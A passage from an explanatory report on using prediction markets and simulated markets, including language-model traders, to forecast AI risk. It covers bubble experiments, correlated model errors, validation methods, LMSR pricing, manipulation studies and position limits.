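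These results apply only partly to forecasts. In a goods market, a buyer knows what the good is worth to her, so she can trade well without learning why the seller wants to sell. A forecasting contract is eventually worth the same to everyone who holds it, and the main difficulty is estimating that value. An automated market maker also removes the haggling that stopped GPT-5.4 from trading. But if the forecasting market used an order book, traders' reluctance to accept offers could keep information out of the price.

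Asset markets add the problem of speculation. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market where six traders repeatedly forecast the price of an asset. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. But the market price depends on the forecasts themselves:

price = (mean forecast + 3) / 1.05

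The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so the higher forecast nearly comes true. Traders earn more when their forecasts are close to the actual price, so predicting a bubble is profitable if others predict one too.

Five of the models produced bubbles, four of them in every run. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini Flash models kept the price at or near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only when its step-by-step reasoning was on.

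Markets that mixed different models were harder to predict than markets of copies of a single model. When six models traded together, about half of 50 runs had a bubble, even though only two of the six produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Some bubbles came after a long calm period.

In another test, Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B. It soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would predict. This earned it more than the others, but also widened the price swings. The skill that Galanis's traders lacked can therefore make a price less accurate when traders are rewarded for predicting one another.

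A contract on an event outside the market limits this kind of speculation, because high forecasts can't make the event happen. A trader who pays 90 cents for the contract and holds it until it expires loses all 90 if the event doesn't happen. But a trader who plans to sell earlier also cares about the resale price, so speculation may be more of a problem when the payout is decades away.

### Predicting whether findings replicate

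Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used artificial traders to estimate whether a published finding will hold up when other scientists repeat the study, a question that experts also judge. The traders are small programs rather than language models. They were trained on the results of 402 earlier replications, and each program represents one of those cases.

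Software converts a new paper into 41 measurements, including its statistical evidence and facts about its authors and journal. A program then buys contracts if the paper is similar enough to the program's own case and the price is low enough. Some programs buy only contracts that pay if the finding replicates, and others buy only contracts that pay if it doesn't. Training keeps the profitable programs and adds altered copies of them.

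In April 2023, researchers from six fields traded alongside these programs on 30 findings whose replication results were not yet public. The programs also traded among themselves on all 30, and the researchers did the same on 15.

When the programs traded alone, every final price was between 61 and 76 cents. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, they predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, and 17 did. With researchers in the market, prices ranged from 35 to 90 cents, but only 16 of the 30 predictions were right. The final prices give these Brier scores:

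| Market | All 30 findings | The 15 that researchers also traded alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.249 | 0.262 |
| Programs and researchers | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Researchers only | – | 0.244 |

All five scores are close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that adding people generally matched or improved on the programs' forecasts. The average absolute error was lower with people included in four of the six fields, but with only five findings per field, these differences could easily be due to chance.

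The programs also need past cases that resemble the new one. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier market of this type. It was right 89.4% of the time on findings that at least one program traded on, but those were only about a third of all the findings. There are no past AI catastrophes to train such programs on.

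### A hundred copies are not a hundred experts

Copies of a language model in a market share the same training, even if one is told to act as a biologist, another as an economist and a third as a computer scientist. The roles might bring out different arguments, but if the training left the model with a mistaken idea about AI, most of the copies would probably repeat it.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* forecasters are right on average, each has an error with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The variance of their average forecast is

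*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. The group is therefore only as accurate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) forecasters with independent errors, and this number never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between pairs of models on 568 forecasting questions, using GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average of 0.77. Earlier research found typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and the table uses 0.2.

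| Forecasters | Equivalent number if *ρ* = 0.2 | Equivalent number if *ρ* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.3 |

With a correlation of 0.77, averaging even an unlimited number of models would give a typical error only 12% smaller than a single model's. If the same correlation applied to the four models in AIRO, averaging their forecasts would be about as good as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters.

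The true figure for AIRO could be lower or higher. Some of the measured correlation may come from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, which push everyone's errors in the same direction. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that more capable models' errors are more strongly correlated.

The same problem appears outside forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but a vote doesn't identify which one. A market could do better than a vote only if the models that were right also bet more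 than the others.

Forecasting models can make similar mistakes even when they have different designers and aren't language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) looked at 28 models that forecast COVID-19 cases. Averaging their forecasts should have improved accuracy by 97% if the models were unbiased and had independent errors, but the actual improvement was 34%.

Using different models still helps somewhat. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of calls among models forecasting questions from a Metaculus tournament. With five calls, the best allocation used four models: a specially trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best allocation included more than one model for every number of calls tested.

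In a market, shared evidence can also make the price worse than any single forecast. Suppose three copies of a model start with a 0.1% chance of extinction, read the same report, and each move to 3%, which multiplies the odds by 30.9. The right joint estimate is still 3%, but if each copy treats the others' trades as separate evidence, it will apply that multiplier three times and the price will go to 97 cents. Galanis's experiment could not produce this error because the three facts were independent and every trader knew who had which clues. Copies of a model trading on AI risk would have overlapping evidence and would not know which evidence the others had.

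## How are simulated markets checked against real ones?

Galanis could tell when his language-model traders had reached the wrong price because he had written the facts they were betting on. Nobody knows the right price for a contract on AI risk, so a researcher who simulates one needs some other reason to trust the result. She can look for it in four checks, each harder to pass than the one before:

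1. The model recovers values that the researcher put in. She generates artificial prices with known settings, then tries to work out the settings from the prices. Failure rules out her method of estimation, but success says nothing about real traders.
2. The model reproduces statistical regularities of real prices, such as how often large jumps occur. This can rule out a model whose prices are too calm or too erratic.
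3. The model reproduces the path of a particular market. This can rule out a model that reacts to news too slowly or too strongly, although a model with enough adjustable settings can follow almost any path.
4. The model predicts a market that the researcher did not use to fit it. This can rule out a model that only followed the earlier path because someone had adjusted it to do so.

Few simulations get far down this list. Nay and colleagues used real temperatures in their historical run but had no real market to compare it with. Smart and colleagues compared their price errors with those in real elections, but only by rough size. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding (2019) wrote in *The stylized facts of prediction markets* that there was no way to validate quantitative models of prediction markets. To provide one, they compiled regularities from 3,385 political markets on the exchange PredictIt.

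### Random traders and a Taiwanese exchange

An earlier comparison of this kind did exist. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical properties of agent-based models in markets with continuous double auction mechanism*, compared simulated markets with the Taiwan Political Exchange, a website where people traded political futures. They tried zero-intelligence traders and two kinds that respond to the market:

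- Zero-intelligence-plus traders start from random offers, but adjust them in response to the latest bid, offer or trade.
- Gjerstad-Dickhaut traders use past offers to estimate how likely others are to accept each price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit.

The main runs had 2,500 traders and lasted 200 simulated days, with 2,000 rounds per day. In each round, the program picked one buyer and one seller at random, and they traded if the bid was higher than the offer.

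Several quantities on the real exchange followed a power law, which means that their frequency falls in proportion to a power of their size. With an exponent of −2, for example, traders with 100 trading partners are a hundredth as common as traders with 10. Tseng and colleagues compared the exponents:

| Quantity | Zero-intelligence | Zero-intelligence-plus | Gjerstad-Dickhaut | Taiwan exchange |
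|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading partners per trader | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Size of trader communities | −1.36 | −1.55 | −1.50 | −1.2 |
| Time between trades | −1.36 | −1.84 | Not defined | −1.3 |

A community here is a group of traders who rarely trade with one another, presumably because they agree about the price. Simulated community sizes and times between trades matched those on the exchange fairly well, especially for the zero-intelligence traders, although a round of the simulation doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of real time. The number of trading partners did not match. On the exchange, traders with 100 partners were about 140 times rarer than traders with 10, but among zero-intelligence traders they were only about three times rarer.

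Tseng and colleagues also looked at price changes. In real financial markets, large jumps are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Only the zero-intelligence traders clearly reproduced this, and even their jumps were less extreme than real ones. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these traders, the simplest of the three, described real markets best. With these traders, however, the price never settles, whereas the other two kinds bring it close to where supply equals demand.

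Each of these simulated traders had a private value or cost for a good, but none was betting on anything, and the simulation contained no election, news or payout. If heavy tails and trader communities appear in a market with no beliefs to aggregate, finding them in a simulated market on AI risk would be no evidence that its price combines what the traders know. Restocchi, McGroarty and colleagues (2023), in *Opinion Dynamics Explain Price Formation in Prediction Markets*, explain prices quite differently, using traders who hold opinions and belong to a social network. Both mechanisms can produce realistic prices, so we can't tell from realism alone which one is at work.

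Patterns tied to the event being forecast are more informative. In the Iowa presidential markets, *Price dynamics in political prediction markets* found that volatility rises sharply as the settlement date approaches, unlike in other financial markets. A simulation with no settlement date can't reproduce this. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market*, studied more than 300,000 contracts and found that prices become more accurate as a market nears closing, but that cheap contracts win far less often than their buyers need to break even.

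But even random traders like Othman's can overprice long shots, so a simulation could reproduce Kalshi's bias for the wrong reason.

### Inferring beliefs during a basketball game

Researchers can make a closer comparison by following one market minute by minute. In *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Hassoun (2026) tried to infer traders' beliefs from Polymarket's order book during a May 2025 game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics.

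An order book shows only some traders' beliefs. If the price is 50 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 51% has little to gain from posting an offer, while one who thinks it is 80% has a lot. So in a market with few traders, the visible orders come mostly from people with more extreme views.

Hassoun's model assumes that beliefs follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. It multiplies this curve by a filter that removes most of the beliefs near the current price:

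visible orders at *p* ∝ beliefs at *p* × filter at *p*

A program then adjusts the curve and the filter until their product fits the volume of orders at each price. In principle, the same method can distinguish a market where traders roughly agree from one where they hold opposing views, even if both have the same price.

Early in the second quarter, when Boston led 24–13, the curve Hassoun fitted to the visible orders gave Boston an average chance of winning of 82%. In the final minute, with New York ahead 91–90, the figure was 24%. Over 100 snapshots, the estimates helped predict later changes in the market price, but the price didn't help predict the estimates.

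The analysis covers one game, and Hassoun claims no formal measure of how well the model fits. Nobody asked the traders what they believed, so the inferred beliefs can't be compared with real ones. The analysis also treats the market price as the mean of the hidden beliefs, so it can't test whether the two are equal, which is the point Manski disputed with Wolfers and Zitzewitz.

### How far each trade moves the price

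Another chapter of the thesis estimates how strongly prices respond to traders' beliefs. Let *x* be the log-odds of the current price and *e* the log-odds of the traders' belief. In the model, trading moves the price to

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *κ*(*e* − *x*)

Here *κ* is the traders' tolerance for risk divided by the liquidity of an LMSR market maker. Greater liquidity means it takes more trading to move the price. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and traders believe the chance is 73%. If *κ* is 0.5, the price moves to 62 cents. If *κ* is 1, it moves all the way to 73 cents, and if *κ* is 2, it overshoots to 88 cents.

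Hassoun first generated artificial prices with known values of *κ* and tried to recover those values. The method only partly passed this check, the easiest of the four. The estimates rose and fell with the true value when beliefs were moderately persistent, but this relationship weakened when beliefs drifted slowly. A price may move slowly because traders are cautious or because their beliefs are changing slowly, and Hassoun acknowledges that prices alone can't determine *κ*.

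Under Hassoun's equations, this problem can make the estimate of *κ* 2.5 times its true value. Suppose *κ* is 0.2 and half of any change in belief carries over to the next period. The price then has exactly the same correlations over time as it would if *κ* were 0.5 and 80% of a change in belief carried over. The formula for estimating *κ* gives 0.5 in both cases.

Hassoun then applied the formula to about 32,000 short windows of Polymarket trading and compared each window's closing price with the eventual outcome. The average Brier score was lowest, at 0.181, in a group of windows where *κ* averaged 0.97. It was 0.186 in the group with the lowest *κ* (average 0.43) and 0.199 in the group with the highest (average 2.83). Hassoun concludes that prices are most accurate when they respond to trades neither too weakly nor too strongly.

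The evidence against strong responses is much better than the evidence against weak ones. The gap between 0.181 and 0.186 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is probably larger, because many windows come from the same market and share an outcome. The groups may also differ in question difficulty, which would change their Brier scores regardless of *κ*.

The model may not suit Polymarket either. This chapter treats Polymarket as mainly an automated market maker, while the chapter on the basketball game treats it as an order book. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, reports that Polymarket has run an order book since 2021, and *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that major platforms now generally rely on order books. If Polymarket runs an order book, it has no LMSR liquidity setting for *κ* to measure.

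Even with an LMSR market maker, the equation works only when *κ* is small, because it ignores how a trader's own purchases raise the price she pays. If she accounts for this, she closes a fraction *κ*/(1 + *κ*) of the gap between the price and her belief, so she never overshoots. Yet about 57% of the Polymarket windows have estimates above 1. Some of these may reflect prices bouncing between buyers' bids and sellers' offers. The estimates are still useful for describing how jumpy a price is, but they are a poor measure of how much risk traders will accept.

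### Two markets with the same price

Beliefs and wealth are as hard to separate as beliefs and caution. Suppose traders have logarithmic utility, so that the price is their wealth-weighted mean belief, and two markets both price a contract on an AI incident at 3 cents:

- In market A, traders with $900 between them believe the chance is 1%, and traders with $100 believe it is 21%.
- In market B, traders with $500 believe the chance is 2%, and traders with another $500 believe it is 4%.

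This is an identification problem, in which more than one set of causes fits the data equally well. A simulation with either set of traders would match the price perfectly. An official would want to know which simulation was right, because market A contains a minority who put the danger at seven times the market price. Hassoun gives a starker example, in which a price of 60 cents could mean that everyone thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening, or that some traders are certain it will happen and the rest are certain it won't.

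A series of contracts can help to tell the markets apart. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) analyses a model by Kets and colleagues in which traders bet repeatedly on the same kind of event and their wealth changes after each outcome. If the traders in markets A and B did this without changing their beliefs, the next price would be:

| Outcome of the first contract | Next price in market A | Next price in market B |
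|---|---|---|
| No incident | 2.6 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Incident | 15 cents | 3.3 cents |

The difference is usually small because incidents are rare, but it becomes obvious after one. Even a jump to 15 cents would be ambiguous, because traders in market B might have seen the incident and changed their minds. The researcher would need to ask them what they believed before and after the incident.

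### Replaying old markets

A researcher can put one artificial trader into a recording of a real market instead of simulating a whole market. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) does this with data from Kalshi. Its first release contains four episodes from January 2026, one on the price of Bitcoin, one on the temperature in New York, and two on American football.

The program replays the recorded orders and trades in sequence. Every few minutes, the tested trader sees the order book and its own holdings, and can buy, sell or wait. If it accepts an existing offer, it trades at once and pays a fee of up to 1.75 cents per contract. If it posts its own offer, it pays a quarter of that fee but waits behind earlier orders. Contracts pay out according to what really happened, and the same decisions always produce the same result.

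Arora and Malpani tested three traders, each with $1,000 per episode. The first made occasional random trades and lost $5.13 in total. The second used OpenAI's small language model GPT-4.1 nano and lost $110.62. The third followed a simple rule, betting that prices would return to their recent average, and made $66.68, nearly all of it on Bitcoin.

The language model lost so much mainly because it traded so many contracts. It lost about 5.3 cents per contract on 2,077 contracts, while the random trader lost about 6.2 cents per contract on 83. These results cover only four episodes, so they are weak evidence about forecasting skill.

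The main limit of replay is that recorded prices don't react to the tested trader. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of an AI disaster and buys every contract on offer at 3 cents. On a real exchange, the price would rise, and others might sell to it or suspect it had better information. In a replay, the other orders continue unchanged. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that they don't model strategic interaction with other traders. Replay can therefore show whether a small trader would have made money, but not whether a market full of such traders would settle on a good price.

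To find out how a real price reacts, someone has to trade in a live market. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes a large field experiment in which researchers did this. They tested predictions including that a disturbed price returns more slowly as it nears its original level, and that markets with more traders are harder to manipulate. Smart and colleagues simulated how a price recovers from a rich trader's influence, so data from this kind of experiment could test their model in a way that a replay can't.

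### When the model already knows the answer

Replay has another weakness if the tested trader is a language model. If the model was trained after the January 2026 games, its training data may include the scores. It could then make a large profit from memorized results, even if it was instructed to act as though the game hadn't started. This problem is called leakage. GPT-4.1 nano was trained before these games, but newer models may not have been.

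The safest guard is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) does this with open questions from Polymarket. Each AI model submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterward, so nobody can read them early or change them later. Each model's score is the market's Brier score minus its own, so a model that just copies the market price gets zero.

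The drawback is that results take a long time to arrive. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market's Brier score, and about four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01. The 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions after three years.

Researchers who can't wait can choose past questions that were resolved after the model's training data ends. They must then ensure that everything else the model is given, including search results and prices, dates from before the forecast. This is less secure than a sealed forecast, since an article with an old date may have been updated later.

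Even without a language model, a test's result can depend on the dates of its data. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, reconstructed Polymarket's prices at set times before each NBA game, using only trades made by then. They developed a trading strategy on games from 2025 and froze it before the 2026 season. The strategy made a profit on the late-2025 games used to select it, but the profit was small enough to be luck, and the strategy lost money in 2026.

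Jia and colleagues tested a trading strategy, but their procedure would also work for a simulated market. A researcher could fit a simulation to one set of prices, freeze its settings, and compare its predictions with prices from a later period. Nay, Smart, Tseng and their colleagues did not try this.

### What a check for an AI-risk market would need

A simulated market on AI risk starts with experts' beliefs and turns them into a price. To check that step, a researcher would need to know what real experts believed, how they traded and what price resulted. Parts of this data already exist:

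| What the check needs | What exists | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' stated beliefs, recorded beside their trades | Beliefs from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel; trades by account in the dataset from Jia and colleagues | Both for the same people |
| Near-term questions with known outcomes | 38 from the 2022 tournament; 2.4 million Polymarket markets with linked trades and outcomes | Several hundred about harm from AI |
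| Prices held back from fitting | Trade archives that researchers can split by date | Prices from markets where AI experts trade |

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers every trade on the first version of Polymarket's exchange, from November 2022 to April 2026. The blockchain record correctly shows whether a buyer or a seller started each trade, but Polymarket's public order feed is a poor substitute. Dubach found that inferring this from the feed was right only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

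Most of these markets are also about other subjects. In Dubach's sample of 600, 58% were about cryptocurrency and 24% about sport. They can still show how trading costs affect cheap contracts. For contracts below 10 cents, the typical gap between the midpoint price and the nearest offer was 13% to 18% of the price. At 3 cents, this gap is about half a cent, so a trader who thinks the chance is 3.3% has no reason to accept an offer. In a simulation without this cost, her belief would affect the price when it might not in a real market.

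Researchers could collect the missing data without waiting for a catastrophe. Experts on the panel could state probabilities for a few hundred questions about AI incidents in the coming year, then trade contracts on the same questions with real money. Researchers would fit a simulation to half the questions and use it to predict the contract prices for the other half from the experts' stated beliefs. If its predictions were no closer to the real prices than a plain average of those beliefs, there would be little reason to use the simulation.

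## How do the trading rules change the forecast?

To run that test, researchers would have to decide how the experts trade, what they pay in fees and how much each may bet. Experts with the same beliefs can produce different prices under different rules. A market on a rare disaster is especially sensitive to these choices, because an error of two cents can triple the price.

### The LMSR formula

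Suppose an LMSR market maker sells the usual $1 contracts as "yes" contracts, along with "no" contracts that pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. If traders hold *y* yes contracts and *n* no contracts, the formula's cost function is

*C* = *b* ln(*e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + *e*<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>)

A trader pays the difference between *C* after her purchase and *C* before it. The price of the next small fraction of a yes contract is the rate at which *C* rises with *y*:

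*p* = *e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + *e*<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>)

Before anyone trades, both exponentials equal 1 and the price is 50 cents. Each yes contract then adds 1/*b* to the log-odds of the price, and each no contract subtracts the same amount. If *b* is $100, the first ten yes contracts cost $5.12 and raise the price to 52.5 cents.

The operator chooses *b*, which also sets the most it can lose in subsidizing the forecast. At the start, *C* is *b* ln 2. If traders buy yes contracts until the price is almost $1, *C* is almost equal to *y*, so they have paid about *y* − *b* ln 2. If the event happens, the operator owes them *y* and loses about *b* ln 2, or $69 when *b* is $100.

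When there are few traders, opening a market at 50 cents pulls the forecast for a rare disaster upward. The market could open at 3 cents instead, but the operator could then lose *b* ln(1/0.03), or $351, if the disaster happened.

When *b* is small, any trader, informed or careless, can move the price cheaply. In the table, the starting price is 3 cents and the assumed true probability is 1%.

| *b* | Operator's largest loss, opening at 50 cents | Price after someone buys 10 yes contracts on a whim | Stake needed to correct the price from 3 cents to 1 cent | Expected profit from the correction |
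|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $14 | 4.9 cents | $22 | 18 cents |
| $100 | $69 | 3.3 cents | $110 | 92 cents |
| $1,000 | $693 | 3.03 cents | $1,099 | $9.22 |

*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* advises operators to balance liquidity against accuracy when choosing such settings, and notes that other researchers have designed a market maker that adapts its liquidity. But no setting of *b* solves the problem in the last two columns, because the profit is the same small share of the stake whatever the value of *b*.

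### Correcting a price that is too high

Take the middle row, where *b* is $100. A trader who knows that the true probability is 1% buys about 112 no contracts for $109.86. If there is no disaster, they pay $111.90 and she gains $2.04. If there is one, she loses her whole stake. Her expected profit is

0.99 × $2.04 − 0.01 × $109.86 = $0.92

That is a return of 0.84% over the life of the contract, and her money is locked up until it expires. By comparison, a trader who knows that a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents would stake $22 for an expected profit of $2.01, or 9%.

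The return is also much higher when the price of a rare disaster is too low. If the price were 1 cent and the true probability 3%, a trader could correct it with a stake of $2.04 and expect to gain $1.32, a return of 64%. Traders with limited money will therefore correct an underestimate of a rare disaster more readily than an overestimate. This may be one reason prediction markets overprice long shots.

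An order book also gives traders little incentive to correct small overestimates of unlikely events. Someone who sells a contract at 3 cents must set aside 97 cents of her own to cover the possible $1 payout, and if the true probability is 1%, she expects to gain only 2 cents.

Fees can make it unprofitable to correct the price. A fee on each trade keeps out people whose estimates are close to the price, as Polymarket's other trading costs do. A fee on withdrawals can deter more trading. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* mentions that Manifold charged 5% on withdrawals from a set of markets that paid out in dollars. If the trader above faced that fee, she would get back $106.30 after winning, less than she had paid in. Even if everyone knew that the true probability was 1%, nobody would deposit new money to bet against the disaster until the price rose above about 6 cents. Traders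 who leave their winnings on the exchange can spread the fee over many bets, so it would affect them less.

Many order books also have a minimum price step. If the step is one cent, nobody can offer a contract for less than that. The 2026 expert panel's 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would then look the same as a chance of one in a million. A step of a tenth of a cent would allow a price of 0.3 cents, but the next price up would be a third higher. An LMSR market maker can quote any price, unless the website rounds it.

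### Order book or market maker?

Klingert and Meyer (2018), in *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms*, simulated an order book and the LMSR to find out how much the choice between them matters. They started from a laboratory experiment with an order book that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006.

In the simulation's standard version, 12 traders each start with 200 units of money and two shares in an asset that will pay 0, 40 or 100. Each trader knows one value that the asset won't pay. If the true value is 40, half the traders have ruled out 0 and the other half have ruled out 100, so together they know the answer.

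Klingert and Meyer had argued in *Effectively combining experimental economics and multi-agent simulation* (2012) for alternating between laboratory experiments and simulation. Here they used the real participants' orders to choose among simple trading rules for the artificial traders. The best fit was a version of zero intelligence in which each trader sets random prices, limited by its own estimate of the asset's value. They chose *b* so that the market maker's largest loss matched what the order book's sponsor would have to pay out.

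| Result, averaged over 100 runs | Order book | LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trades, true value 40 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Squared error, true value 40 | 224 | 110 |
| Squared error, true value 40, a third of traders fully random | 640 | 114 |
| Squared error, true value 0 | 1,322 | 1,793 |
| Squared error, true value 100 | 1,692 | 1,850 |

The LMSR produced more trades and a steadier price than the order book. In the standard version, a single step could move the order book's price by as much as 47 units but the LMSR's by only 5, so random traders did little harm to the LMSR. But the LMSR was not more accurate overall. The order book had the smaller error in 630 of the 1,215 combinations of traders, money, time and true values that Klingert and Meyer tried.

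The results for true values of 0 and 100 seem to favour an order book over LMSR for rare disasters, where the right price is also close to one end of the scale. Klingert and Meyer attribute LMSR's larger error to traders running short of money before they can push the price far enough. The error did fall when each trader started with 300 units instead of 200.

Most of the error, though, arises because the standard traders never learn from one another. When the true value is 0, traders who have ruled out 40 think the asset is worth 50 on average, and those who have ruled out 100 think it is worth 20. The mean of these estimates is 35, and a price of 35 has a squared error of 1,225, close to what the order book produced. No amount of money would make these traders push the price to 0. The two sets of rules might rank differently in a simulation with traders who do learn.

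People in small groups don't always learn from each other. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, gave groups of three students a simple task and a complex one. In the simple task, the experimenters picked one of two coins, which landed heads 20% and 40% of the time. Each student saw a few flips of the chosen coin, and the group forecast the next one. The complex task had three coins in an unknown order, so there were eight possible results, each with its own contract.

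The groups tried two methods besides an order book and the LMSR. In a betting pool, as at a racetrack, the winners share the money. In a repeated poll, students stated their probabilities five times, saw the group's average after each round, and were all paid according to how accurate the last average was. The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the forecast that its members' combined information supported.

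| Method | Error in the simple task | Error in the complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| LMSR | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The order book did well with one coin but was the worst method with three. Traders had more contracts to choose from, yet they made only 2.6 trades a minute, compared with 5 in the simple task, and almost half of those trades were in two of the eight contracts. The LMSR did better on the complex task, but the last trade sets its forecast, so one confused student could spoil it. The poll averaged out such mistakes, and because everyone earned the same reward, nobody gained by misleading the others.

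No method did well in the complex task. The poll beat a forecast based on prior knowledge alone in 31% of rounds, the LMSR did so in 25%, and the order book never did. Only four groups used each method in each task, so the small differences between methods, including the one between the poll and the LMSR here, may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the order book's failure.

A single contract on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 is more like the simple task. But an official would probably also want to know about earlier dates and particular causes, and just three linked yes-or-no questions have eight possible results. An order book for all eight would be a poor choice with only a dozen experts.

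### Does a manipulated price recover?

In their 2006 experiment on manipulation, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some participants extra if the price was high, and these participants made higher offers. The others responded by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it had been without manipulators. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can make a price more accurate, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's bad bets attracts informed traders.

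This defence works best when the other traders know roughly what the contract is worth. The economist Colin Camerer tested it at racetracks by placing bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelling them before the race. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But horse races happen every day, and bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi found much longer-lasting effects on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bet on "yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet on "no" in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. The gap between the "yes" and "no" groups was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

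Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the price change in a week, while the others undid 17%. Prices also recovered faster if Metaculus had the same question, presumably because traders could check the price against an outside estimate, but this difference was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi did not randomly assign either feature, so other differences between the markets may explain the faster recovery.

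Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and each bet cost at most about $2 in a currency that users could only give to charity. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in 110 of Manifold's dollar markets, moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved only partway back within a week. They seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

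Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation may explain why a manipulated price doesn't always recover fully. It has 11 traders whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After a manipulator moves the price from 50 to 55 cents, these traders undo only about 40% of the change, even though none of them has changed their mind. They dislike risk and have limited money, so they don't bet enough against the manipulator to restore the price fully. They undo less of the change if they revise their beliefs towards the price, and more if they all start with the same belief. Forecasters disagree widely about AI risk, so a manipulated price in a market on it would probably recover slowly.

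The experiment excluded the kind of market that would matter most for AI risk. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. Their limit on the cost of each bet also removed many markets with prices near 0% or 100%.

In a market on a rare disaster, raising the price is far cheaper than lowering it again. With an LMSR market maker and *b* at $100, a manipulator can raise the price from 1 cent to 3 cents for $2.04, but another trader must stake $110, or 54 times as much, to bring it back. If the true probability is 1%, the manipulator expects to lose 92 cents and the other trader expects to gain the same amount. Manifold uses a different formula, based on the market maker's reserves of yes and no contracts, and the ratio of the two stakes is about 57 for a market opened at 50%.

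If a sponsor set *b* at $1 million, raising the price from 1 cent to 3 cents would cost about $20,000. That is still a small sum for a company or campaign group if an important law depends on the forecast. The sponsor could lose up to $693,000 on a market opened at 50 cents.

### Rich traders and position limits

In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump had moved the election price on Polymarket. The newspaper later identified a French trader who had spread his bets over several accounts and paid for private opinion polls. He said he only wanted to make money. Trump won, but a single election can't show whether the bets made the price more accurate.

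While the bets were being placed, other traders couldn't tell from the price whether the buyer was well informed, overconfident or trying to influence the campaign. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change in a very large market would last longer than the ones they caused, because reversing it would cost more and other traders might think that whoever made such an expensive bet knew something.

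The obvious way to reduce a rich trader's influence is a position limit, which caps how much each person may bet. The Iowa markets allowed each trader to invest no more than $500. Suppose a hundred traders with $100 each believe that the chance of a disaster is 3%, and one trader with $10,000 believes that it is 30%. If they all have logarithmic utility, the price is 16.5 cents. If a limit gives the rich trader the same weight as everyone else, the price is 3.3 cents. This makes the forecast much better if she is wrong. But if she works at an AI company and has seen alarming test results, the limit keeps the most important information in the market from moving the price much. In the simulated election market, too, a limit would have reduced the rich trader's influence whether its belief was right or wrong.

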